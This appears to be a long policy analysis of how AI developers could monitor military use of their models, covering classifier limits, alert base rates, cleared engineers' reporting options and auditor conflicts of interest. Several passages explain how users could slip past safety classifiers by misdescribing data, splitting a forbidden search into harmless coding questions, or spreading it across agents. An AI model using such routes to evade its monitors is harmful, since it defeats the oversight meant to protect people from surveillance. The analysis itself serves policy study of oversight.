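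A partner could supply the classifier instead. Amodei wrote in a staff memo that Palantir had offered one to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he dismissed it as a way to placate unhappy employees. The Decoder cites a person familiar with OpenAI's plans who said OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon contract. A classifier from Palantir would have put a company that depends on government business in charge of the alerts.

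### Amodei's "safety theater" criticism

In the same memo, which leaked in early March, Amodei made his main criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. He wrote that such measures were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. According to The Decoder, he argued that a model lacks the facts it would need to apply the rules, such as whether a human will review its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the data concerns Americans or foreigners, and whether people consented to its collection. A user can often defeat a refusal by giving the model a false description of the data.

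Amodei was attacking a competitor that had just won the contract his company lost, and his percentages reflect his impression rather than a measurement. Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised for the memo within days, after criticism, some of it from people sympathetic to Anthropic. His technical argument does not depend on his tone, though, and it also applies to Claude's trained refusals, which a false description could defeat in the same way.

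OpenAI gave its fullest reply to Anthropic before the leak, in response to Amodei's public statement of 26 February. It argued that its contract, safety stack, cloud deployment and cleared staff provide layers of protection for its red lines, and that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov largely support this criticism, and a filter that OpenAI controls would be a real improvement on a monitor that Anthropic cannot read.

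However, the layers don't give the developer the missing facts. In September, OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines" it had publicly announced. To do that reliably, the tools would have to recognise those uses. On surveillance, OpenAI relied partly on the Pentagon's assurance that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. That assurance is a reason to expect few breaches, but it doesn't help OpenAI detect one.

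### Why a classifier cannot see purpose

A classifier reads text and may also receive the earlier conversation, any attached files and some account information. It does not see the order the analyst is carrying out, the source of a purchased file, or what happens to the answer.

An analyst searching the file of phone locations for a foreign spy's safe house might ask the model to find where each phone stays overnight. Another analyst could use the same words to get the home addresses of people at a protest in Ohio. Coordinates in the file might reveal that the phones are in the United States, but a user could remove them and ask only for a general method. The two requests would then be identical, and no improvement in the classifier could separate them.

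The analyst could also divide the work into ordinary programming questions, asking separately for code that finds the most common night-time position in a list of coordinates, code that matches positions to street addresses, and a way to merge two tables. Once the code works, the analyst can run it on millions of records without sending the model another prompt, so the developer's log would contain a few harmless questions and no sign of the search.

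Software agents could make such work easier or harder to detect. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil users had more than 100,000 custom agents by July. If one agent carries out the whole search, the developer's log may contain every step in order, including the final list of names. But if several agents each do a part under different accounts, someone would have to connect their records to detect the search, which a classifier that scores one prompt at a time would not do.

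A breach is easier to recognise when the user states the purpose openly, as people often do when they believe their work is lawful. Account details could also reveal that a user works for the NSA, which OpenAI's agreement excludes. A classifier is therefore more likely to catch careless or candid users than to catch an office that knows the rule and wants to get around it.

### Why most alerts would be false

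When forbidden requests are rare, most of the prompts that even a very accurate classifier flags are false alarms. In a hypothetical example, users send 8.5 million prompts a day, and 1 in 100,000, or 85, are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 77 correct flags and 8,500 false alarms a day.

It would then raise about 77 true alerts and miss eight forbidden prompts. It would also flag about 8,500 innocent ones. Of the roughly 8,600 alerts that day, fewer than 1% would be true:

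true share = (0.00001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9%

If each alert took a reviewer five minutes, reviewing a day's alerts would take about 715 hours, or about 90 people working eight-hour shifts. Every reviewer would need clearance if the prompts were secret.

The assumed volume equals five prompts a day from each of the 1.7 million people who, according to Harper, have used GenAI.mil. Actual use appears to be far lower. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 57 million prompts by late May, or roughly 350,000 a day since the platform's launch in December. At the same error rates, that volume would produce about 350 alerts a day, of which three would be true, and four reviewers could read them all.

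So the workload may be manageable, but the share of alerts that are correct stays the same at either volume. That share depends on how rare forbidden prompts are and how often the classifier is wrong. Outsiders don't know either number for military use. Vincent reports that staff can use ChatGPT on the portal for tasks such as filling out travel forms, so most prompts there are probably innocent. An intelligence office would send a very different mix of prompts.

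A developer could raise the share of alerts that are correct by having a slower, more capable model recheck flagged prompts. If that reduced the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 without missing more forbidden prompts, nearly half of the alerts would be correct. Reviewers could also look for accounts with many alerts. With the original error rates, someone who sent 20 forbidden prompts in a day would trigger about 18 alerts, while a typical innocent user who sent 20 prompts would trigger none.

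But false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. An analyst who lawfully tracks foreign phones would repeatedly set off a surveillance classifier, because the work looks so similar to prohibited surveillance. If reviewers counted alerts by account, they would be led to the offices that do sensitive work. To find out which of those offices were breaking the rule, they would need to know what data each office held and what its orders were.

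### The Iranian school strike

Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in the missile strike that killed children at the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Amnesty International reported more than 150 deaths in all. Investigators from several organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven system. Maven generates and ranks targets and helps match weapons to them, according to *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026). US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

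Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic has no access and so does not know exactly how the military used its models, which fits the court's findings. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policy, because he thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the models. The objection is sound, since he could reasonably say only that he had no evidence of a breach.

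The policy forbade lethal autonomous warfare but not using Claude to help choose targets, so whether the military breached it depends on what the human reviewer did. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude to the system could dilute human judgement. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, fears that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". The prompts alone would not settle whether there was a breach. They might show that Claude put a building on a list, but not whether an officer spent an hour or ten seconds checking it. Any record of the check would be with the Pentagon or in Palantir's system.

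It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. On Science Friday, the journalist Karen Hao cited New York Times reporting that US officials thought it unlikely. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* cites another Times report, which said that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. If so, even a monitor that Anthropic could read might not have flagged the problem, because a request to assess a target looks the same whether the data behind it is current or years old.

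## What can an embedded engineer notice, and whom may the engineer tell?

A prompt log cannot show why an analyst wanted a list of addresses, but someone who works in the same office might know. Suppose the Pentagon posts an OpenAI engineer to a combatant command, where an office has bought the file of phone locations to look for foreign agents. The engineer builds a tool that works out where each phone is overnight and matches that location to an address. Three weeks later an analyst reports that the tool mishandles rural addresses in Ohio, which suggests to the engineer that the office is tracing phones to homes in the United States.

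### Clearance, need to know and compartments

Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a secrecy agreement, and they need that particular information for authorised government work.

Eligibility, usually called a clearance, comes in three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) and doesn't give access to anything by itself. Whoever holds the information decides separately whether each person who asks for it has a need to know. The most sensitive material is also kept in compartments, each with its own list of approved people. An engineer who isn't on a compartment's list may not see the material in it, even with a Top Secret clearance.

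Companies need clearances too. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The clearance made Anthropic eligible to support secret projects but did not let it read the Pentagon's prompts.

### What the builder of a tool gets to see

An engineer who builds the address tool knows that it finds people's homes but may never learn whose, because the work can be done without seeing the real file. The office can supply invented records in the same format, then install the finished tool on a part of the network that the engineer can't access. The results may go to a second office, which combines them with other intelligence and sends its conclusions to a third.

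An embedded engineer still learns some things about the office's work. Column headings show what kind of data the office holds, and error messages sometimes include a line of that data. An office that wants access to another database has to explain roughly why, and the engineer also hears people talk about their work at lunch.

The Ohio fault report is a clue of this sort, but it has innocent explanations. The analyst may have tested the tool on a home town, or a foreign agent may really live near Dayton. To rule these out, the engineer would need to see the analyst's assignment. But fixing an address parser doesn't require the assignment, so the office could properly refuse to show it. OpenAI's March language forbids "deliberate" tracking of Americans, and the assignment is the document most likely to show whether any tracking was deliberate.

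An embedded engineer can notice misuse more easily before a tool is built than after delivery, when the engineer mostly sees technical faults. An office that wants a tool built has to describe it, and it would be hard to give an innocent explanation for a request to match phones to a list of protest dates.

### What the engineer may tell the company

People with access to classified information sign Standard Form 312, a lifelong promise not to reveal that information to anyone unless they have verified that the government has authorised the recipient. The form makes no exception for the signer's employer. Signers who break the promise can lose their clearance, and with it their job.

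Disclosure can also be a crime. Under section 793 of the Espionage Act, a person who lawfully holds national defence information and wilfully passes it to someone "not entitled to receive it" faces up to ten years in prison. If the case involves information rather than documents, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Section 798, which covers communications intelligence, has no such requirement. A prosecution for confiding in one's own chief executive would be unusual, but few engineers would want to risk it.

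Under the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the federal rules for cleared contractors, a contractor may share classified information with its cleared employees who need it for work "essential to the fulfillment" of a classified contract. Whether the engineer may tell a colleague about the Ohio fault therefore depends on what work the contract covers. The people who check for policy breaches have a need to know if the contract makes that checking one of OpenAI's tasks, but probably not if it covers only installation and support, however senior they are.

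OpenAI has not published which of these its contract does, though the blacked-out "System Oversight" section might settle it.

| Person at OpenAI | May the engineer describe the Ohio fault? |
|---|---|
| Cleared engineer on the same project | Yes, in an approved room or on an approved system |
| Cleared safety researcher | Only if reviewing such matters is part of the contract work |
| Cleared senior manager | Only on the same condition, and with separate approval if the data sits in a compartment |
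| Uncleared chief executive or company lawyer | No, except for facts that are unclassified |

The rules require every cleared company to have at least one senior manager cleared to the same level as the company. The company may formally exclude other directors and officers from classified information, which spares them the vetting but also keeps them from hearing about a breach. A contractor also may not give classified information to an outside lawyer hired solely for a court case unless the agency concerned permits it.

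The engineer could still tell headquarters that a compliance question has come up and which clause it concerns, if those facts are unclassified. But even a short message such as "ask about surveillance of Americans at this command" may reveal an intelligence activity. A government security officer could check the wording first, but then the customer would learn of the complaint before the company did.

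The engineer has far more freedom to report concerns on unclassified systems such as GenAI.mil. Pentagon contracts commonly restrict what a supplier may release outside its organisation, and some sensitive data has further handling rules, but the engineer can usually still make an ordinary report to a manager.

### Inspectors general and Congress

The engineer may also go to government watchdogs such as the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking in the department. The inspector general accepts complaints over classified networks and can demand records that OpenAI cannot see, including the analyst's assignment. The position is less secure than it was, because President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others across the government in January 2025.

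The other route is Congress, where the House and Senate intelligence committees oversee spying and the armed services committees oversee military operations. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an agency could easily describe a dispute over a supplier's terms that way.

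Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code protects Pentagon contractors' employees from reprisals for reporting wrongdoing. They may report to members of Congress, an inspector general, officials who manage the contract, or people at their own company who handle misconduct. An employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to the inspector general and later sue.

The protection has several holes:

- It does not authorise the disclosure of secrets. Telling an uncleared compliance officer at OpenAI could be protected under section 4701 and illegal under the Espionage Act.
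- It restrains the employer more than the customer. If a Pentagon official with the authority to do so orders the company to remove the engineer and leaves it no choice, the company may comply.
- It does not apply to work for the intelligence community, which includes the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and other services. A different statute protects contractors there, with a shorter list of people they may tell.
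- It may not cover the agreement at all. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 deal as an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement for prototypes that escapes much of procurement law.

Even a successful report to the inspector general may not help enforce the usage policy, because the inspector general can investigate and correct the office without telling OpenAI, which would then have no breach to act on. Leaks to journalists do reach company leaders, as when reporters revealed in 2025 how an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud. But an engineer who leaks classified information to journalists has no whistleblower protection.

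### Does breaking a private policy count as wrongdoing?

Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers have approved the search of Ohio phones and are right that it is legal. It still breaks OpenAI's March terms. Section 4701 protects an employee who reasonably believes that the information is evidence of one of the following:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a Pentagon contract;
- gross mismanagement of such a contract, or gross waste of Pentagon funds;
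- an abuse of authority relating to such a contract;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

A company's usage policy is not a law or regulation, and "rule" in that phrase most naturally means a government rule. Writing the policy into a contract makes it binding, but breaking a contract is not usually a violation of law in this sense.

"Abuse of authority" is the engineer's best argument. The statute defines it as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the department's mission or with "the successful performance of a contract". That might apply if an official signed a promise not to track Americans and then quietly ignored it. It probably would not apply if the official first asked a lawyer and was told that the clause did not cover a single search. Danger to public safety could cover an unreliable model that directs weapons,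 but would be hard to apply to surveillance.

Protection for an engineer who reports a breach is therefore weakest where the usage policy goes furthest beyond the law. An engineer who reported a breach of OpenAI's February terms would usually be reporting a suspected crime or a broken regulation. The March ban on using purchased data may go beyond the law, so protection for reporting a breach of it is less certain.

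The gap is narrower in practice because the engineer needs only a reasonable belief that a rule was broken, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Surveillance of Americans raises questions under the Fourth Amendment, Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's own intelligence rules, and few engineers could be sure that a search complied with all three. So a careful engineer would first report a possible violation of those rules, then mention the usage policy. This approach would work less well for a red line that has no close legal equivalent, such as Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, since Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

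### When the company "knows" what its engineer knows

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of court-made law, gives the usual rule for deciding what a company knows. What an employee knows counts as the company's knowledge if it matters to the employee's duties, even if the employee never passed it on. If an engineer was hired partly to provide "additional assurance" against surveillance, it would be hard to argue that signs of surveillance were irrelevant to the job.

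There is an exception for facts that the employee has a duty to someone else to keep from the company. The engineer's secrecy agreement seems to create such a duty. But a company with a security clearance is allowed to hold secrets, so a court could find that the engineer had to keep the facts from particular colleagues but not from OpenAI as a whole. The more people OpenAI has with both a clearance and a need to know, the weaker its claim that it could not have known.

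Courts also disagree about whether a company knows everything its employees know separately. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine employees' knowledge. The D.C. Circuit rejected that approach in a 2010 case about SAIC, a government contractor accused of knowingly making false claims. The difference would matter if one engineer knew that the tool found home addresses and another knew that the file covered Ohio.

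A developer can be worse off for knowing about a breach. A party that knows of a serious breach and carries on as normal can lose the right to end the contract over it. OpenAI has told the public that it is "confident" its models cannot be used for mass surveillance of Americans, a statement that would be much harder to defend if one of its employees knew otherwise. Export law can also penalise a seller for what it had reason to know.

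This gives a company a reason to limit what its engineers learn. It could restrict them to invented data, tell them to decline operational details, and send every concern to the customer. Good security practice involves much the same steps, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the company was being cautious or trying not to find out about violations.

The law limits deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts also use this test outside patent law. A manager who told the engineer to stop reading fault reports after the one about Ohio might meet the test, but a manager who made that rule on the first day, before anyone suspected anything, almost certainly would not.

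### The question about the Maduro raid

Asking the people who run the model is also risky. After an Anthropic executive put a question to a software vendor, Michael cited the question against Anthropic.

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that the question came "during a time of active military operations" and that the use was "clearly permitted" under the company's terms. The District Court treated it as undisputed that, before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had given an assurance that Anthropic had no objection. The court's account of the incident does not name the operation or the vendor.

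The names come from press reports, some of which Anthropic submitted to the appeals court. According to Bot Mutiny, the submitted reports described concerns raised with Palantir about the 3 January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested to the court that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic asked Palantir about the Maduro raid. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays a Wall Street Journal report that an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the model had been deployed. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that one executive asked another whether Claude had been used in the raid. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael told much the same story on a podcast. Semafor's *Palantir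 partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that the exchange took place during a regular check-in between the companies, and that the Palantir executive "gathered" from it that Anthropic disapproved. An official told Fox News that the Palantir executive was alarmed and informed the Pentagon.

Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying the company had not discussed them with Palantir either, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The denial and the Journal's version could both be true, because how a model was deployed is arguably a technical matter. The disapproval is the least certain part of the story, since it was one executive's impression of a conversation and reached the public through anonymous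 officials already in a dispute with Anthropic.

By the time Michael wrote his memorandum, the impression had become a security concern. He wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. The District Court saw no logical reason to fear sabotage because of a question that led to no action. It wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions".

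In September, the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a different and broader statute. Bot Mutiny's summary lists the episode among the Pentagon's reasons, but the majority's reasoning focuses on Anthropic's restrictions and its ability to shape each new model through training, so the question may have had little effect on the decision. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, emphasises that the majority looked at what the company does, not why. On that reading, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith when it restricted its model or asked about its use.

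Morse (2026) thinks the full appeals court will probably grant Anthropic's request for a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, a lawyer advising OpenAI about the Ohio fault report would have to warn that even a polite question to the customer might appear in a memorandum like Michael's.

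## Can people paid to make a deployment succeed also police it?

Even if secrecy rules let the engineer report the Ohio fault, a report could cause trouble for the engineer, OpenAI and the official who runs the office, so all three have reasons to prefer an innocent explanation.

### The engineer

Companies usually judge embedded engineers by whether the customer adopts the system and asks for more. OpenAI has not published how it assesses the people it sends to the Pentagon, but an engineer sent to help staff install and use the system succeeds when analysts come to rely on it. Reporting misuse could halt the work, embarrass the staff the engineer works with and end the posting.

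Loyalty to the host team may matter more than pay. An engineer who has spent months with the analysts knows why they care about finding foreign agents, and probably likes them. Even an honest engineer could overlook a breach, because the innocent explanations for the Ohio fault are easier to believe when the analysts are friends.

### The company

The Pentagon contract is worth at most $200 million to OpenAI, whose revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so OpenAI has more reason to fear exclusion than the loss of that money. Its managers know how fast the Pentagon can replace a supplier, because OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work the day after Anthropic's refusal.

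OpenAI also has reasons to enforce its policy, as the public backlash in March showed. But customers and staff can object only to what they hear about, and a breach on a classified network may stay secret for decades. OpenAI would immediately risk its relationship with the Pentagon by confronting it about a breach, but might never face consequences for doing nothing.

The companies' contracts include forecasting the risks of their own models, which creates a related conflict. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the labs have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have stressed risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Warning of an arms race gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI, but a developer that reported misuse by the Pentagon would risk losing its business to a competitor.

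### The official

The official who brought the engineer in also has a stake in the project, because a successful tool helps their career and they face awkward questions if it is suspended. They may also later work for a supplier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 14 large defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2019. People also move from suppliers into government. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Michael Obadal, chosen for the Army's second-ranking civilian post, worked for the weapons start-up Anduril.

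Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, but it does not cover officials who merely hope the company will hire them in three years.

An official who wanted to work for OpenAI might take extra care to follow its usage policy. But most of the OpenAI staff the official meets are there to sell or install the product, and they would be unlikely to welcome a complaint that got it switched off.

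### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the U.S. Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. According to the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they were to be senior advisers who would help guide technology projects. OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony.

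At the launch, an Army spokesman told Breaking Defense that the service would try to prevent conflicts between the officers' duties and their employers' interests. Two weeks later, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four would not withdraw from business dealings with the Pentagon. Another Army spokesman, Steve Warren, replied that they were "not making acquisition decisions". Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported bringing such people into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had done it.

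The Army described stricter rules when it commissioned three more executives in June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) quotes a spokesman, Orlandon Howard, as saying that recusal from any matter affecting the officers' financial interests "is mandatory". The officers must also disclose their finances confidentially and take annual ethics training, and lawyers review each task. The law bars them from choosing vendors, Howard said. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that the Army had not yet given the new officers projects because it was still reviewing their disclosure forms.

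The 2025 and 2026 accounts do not necessarily conflict, because an executive can stay out of Army decisions about Palantir while in uniform and still sell Palantir's software to the Army as a civilian. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told DefenseScoop that Sankar is not allowed to deal with any AI programme as a reservist but had been helpful on managing talent.

These officers still have some influence even when they are recused from contracts. Miller said that the first group had spent time with units and helped arrange for software developers to work in operational ones, which is close to what Palantir and OpenAI sell. These rules all guard the Army against favouritism, but they don't protect OpenAI's usage policy from an OpenAI executive who wants the Army to be a satisfied customer.

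### What the federal conflict rules leave out

The general rules for federal contractors have the same gap. They deal with organisational conflicts of interest, in which a company's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* normally bars a company that writes the complete specifications for a purchase from supplying the product. It also bars a contractor from evaluating its own bids without safeguards. In one of the regulation's examples, a contractor that helps an agency process licence applications from an industry may not also advise the applicants.

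These rules would be relevant if OpenAI's engineers advised a command on which company's model to buy. They don't address the possibility that OpenAI will fail to enforce its own policy because it wants to keep the contract. That bias doesn't harm the government and may well benefit it.

A draft rewrite of the rules might help a little. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025) defines "impaired objectivity" mainly as an incentive to give the government biased advice, but the definition also covers anything that might impair a company's objectivity in performing the contract work. If the contract required OpenAI to check for policy breaches, the company's interest in future sales could meet that definition. Even then, the contracting officer could decide that the benefits outweighed the risk and leave the conflict in place. The draft also exempts purchases of commercial products.

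The rewrite is late in any case. In July, four US senators complained that the rules were still not final two years after the deadline Congress set (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

Even the existing rules may not apply to OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It is an "other transaction", which is not a procurement contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, according to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). Training slides from the Contract & Fiscal Law Department (2023) quote a congressional report that criticised the Missile Defense Agency's use of these agreements because they lacked the usual safeguards against organisational conflicts of interest.

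The same flexibility would let the two sides write their own safeguards. The Pentagon could agree, for example, not to remove an engineer for raising a compliance question, though nothing in the published terms suggests that it has.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether pay changes what inspectors report comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator.

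Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollution. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking and testing the samples. Some auditors apparently took no readings.

The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed how their audits worked:

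- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system, under which auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported only 7% of readings above the limit, while the independent re-checks found 59% above it. Many of the false figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

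The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

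This is encouraging, because the psychologist Max Bazerman and others had suggested in earlier work that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives clearly helped in Gujarat, but an auditor there spent about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment is weak evidence about the loyalty of someone who has shared an office with analysts for months.

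The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The reduction in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on honest reports. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants lost their electricity or water at least once as a penalty. Honest reports to OpenAI would achieve less if the company were afraid to suspend its service.

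India has since adopted part of this approach nationally. Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to audit their own work. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so it is not yet clear how much auditors will depend on the companies they inspect.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

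Boeing's case is closer to that of an embedded engineer, because the people checking the product also worked for the company that wanted it approved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and supervised these employees.

Many of them felt the conflict. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The figures come from a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, which investigated the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

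The committee found that some of the authorised employees knew of problems but did not tell the FAA. One knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work. Pay and supervision can't explain the whole failure. The FAA had also delegated much of the work, and it understood MCAS poorly, partly because Boeing had given it incomplete information.

In December 2020 Congress kept the system of delegation but required the FAA to approve each person Boeing selects and to provide advisers whom these employees can contact directly. It also made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with the employees. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's own reorganisation had left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide temporary layoffs.

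### Arthur Andersen at Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it other services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the other services. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's headquarters, and several of Enron's senior finance staff had come from Andersen.

Carl Bass, one of Andersen's specialists in accounting standards, objected to how Enron accounted for some of its deals. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen took Bass off the account. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

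Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to oversee auditors of public companies and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire auditors, and required audit firms to change the partner in charge of an audit every five years. But the company still pays its auditor. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, and Congress declined.

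The evidence that consulting fees compromise auditors is weaker than one might expect from the Enron scandal. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed American companies and found no link between the fees an auditor earned for other services and its willingness to warn that a client might fail.

### The case for relying on insiders

Insiders know things that an outside inspector would take months to learn. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no sign that long relationships made fraud more likely. Duflo and colleagues partly agree, and suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

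An inspector who visited the office for a day would probably see the phone-location tool working as intended, but the engineer who wrote its address parser would immediately see why a fault in Ohio was odd.

An insider also learns a lot because colleagues talk freely. If analysts saw the engineer as an inspector, they might describe their work less openly or stop reporting faults that involve American addresses. OpenAI could then lose both a useful engineer and its best source of information.

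The argument for keeping insiders is strong, but it does not justify letting the customer or the sales department control their careers. At both Boeing and Andersen, someone inside knew enough to raise an alarm. Some of Boeing's authorised employees kept quiet, and Andersen took Bass off the account for objecting.

### Safeguards that kept the knowledge

The reforms in these cases mostly left knowledgeable people in place and changed who paid, chose or checked them.

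| Safeguard | Effect on knowledge | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and central pay (Gujarat) | The same audit firms kept working | Far fewer false reports, together with re-checks and accuracy pay |
| Unannounced re-checks (Gujarat) | Auditors stayed, and outsiders re-measured only a sample | Part of the same package |
| Regulator approves employees and talks to them directly (Boeing) | Employees stayed close to the design | Unclear, since Boeing still sets their pay |
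| Ban on selling many other services (after Enron) | The auditor stayed but lost what its consultants might have learned | Disputed |
| New lead partner every five years (after Enron) | The firm kept its files and most of its team | Mixed findings |

The Gujarat package has by far the best evidence behind it. A similar approach at OpenAI would keep the engineer in the office but stop sales managers and the host team from cutting the engineer's pay or ending the posting because of a report. Someone else would re-check a random sample of offices, including those where the engineer had found nothing wrong.

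Auditors in the Gujarat system had to write down a number, which a re-check could show to be false. An embedded engineer who ignores the Ohio fault report leaves no record to check. OpenAI would need to require engineers to sign regular statements of what they had seen, even if they usually had nothing unusual to report.

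## How do arms exporters check what buyers do with weapons?

The United States, the largest supplier of weapons to other governments, has required end-use monitoring by law since 1996. This means checking after delivery that buyers keep and use items as they promised. Officials can often establish that a missile is still in its storeroom, but they seldom learn whether a buyer used its weapons for a forbidden purpose, which is closer to what an AI developer such as OpenAI would need to know.

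### Two programmes under one law

Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires the President to set up monitoring that provides "reasonable assurance" that buyers comply with US limits on how they use, transfer and protect weapons. The duty applies only "to the extent practicable", so the law allows monitoring that misses some violations.

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which administers those sales, runs the programme. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies sell abroad under government licences. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the policy office of State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls manages Blue Lantern.

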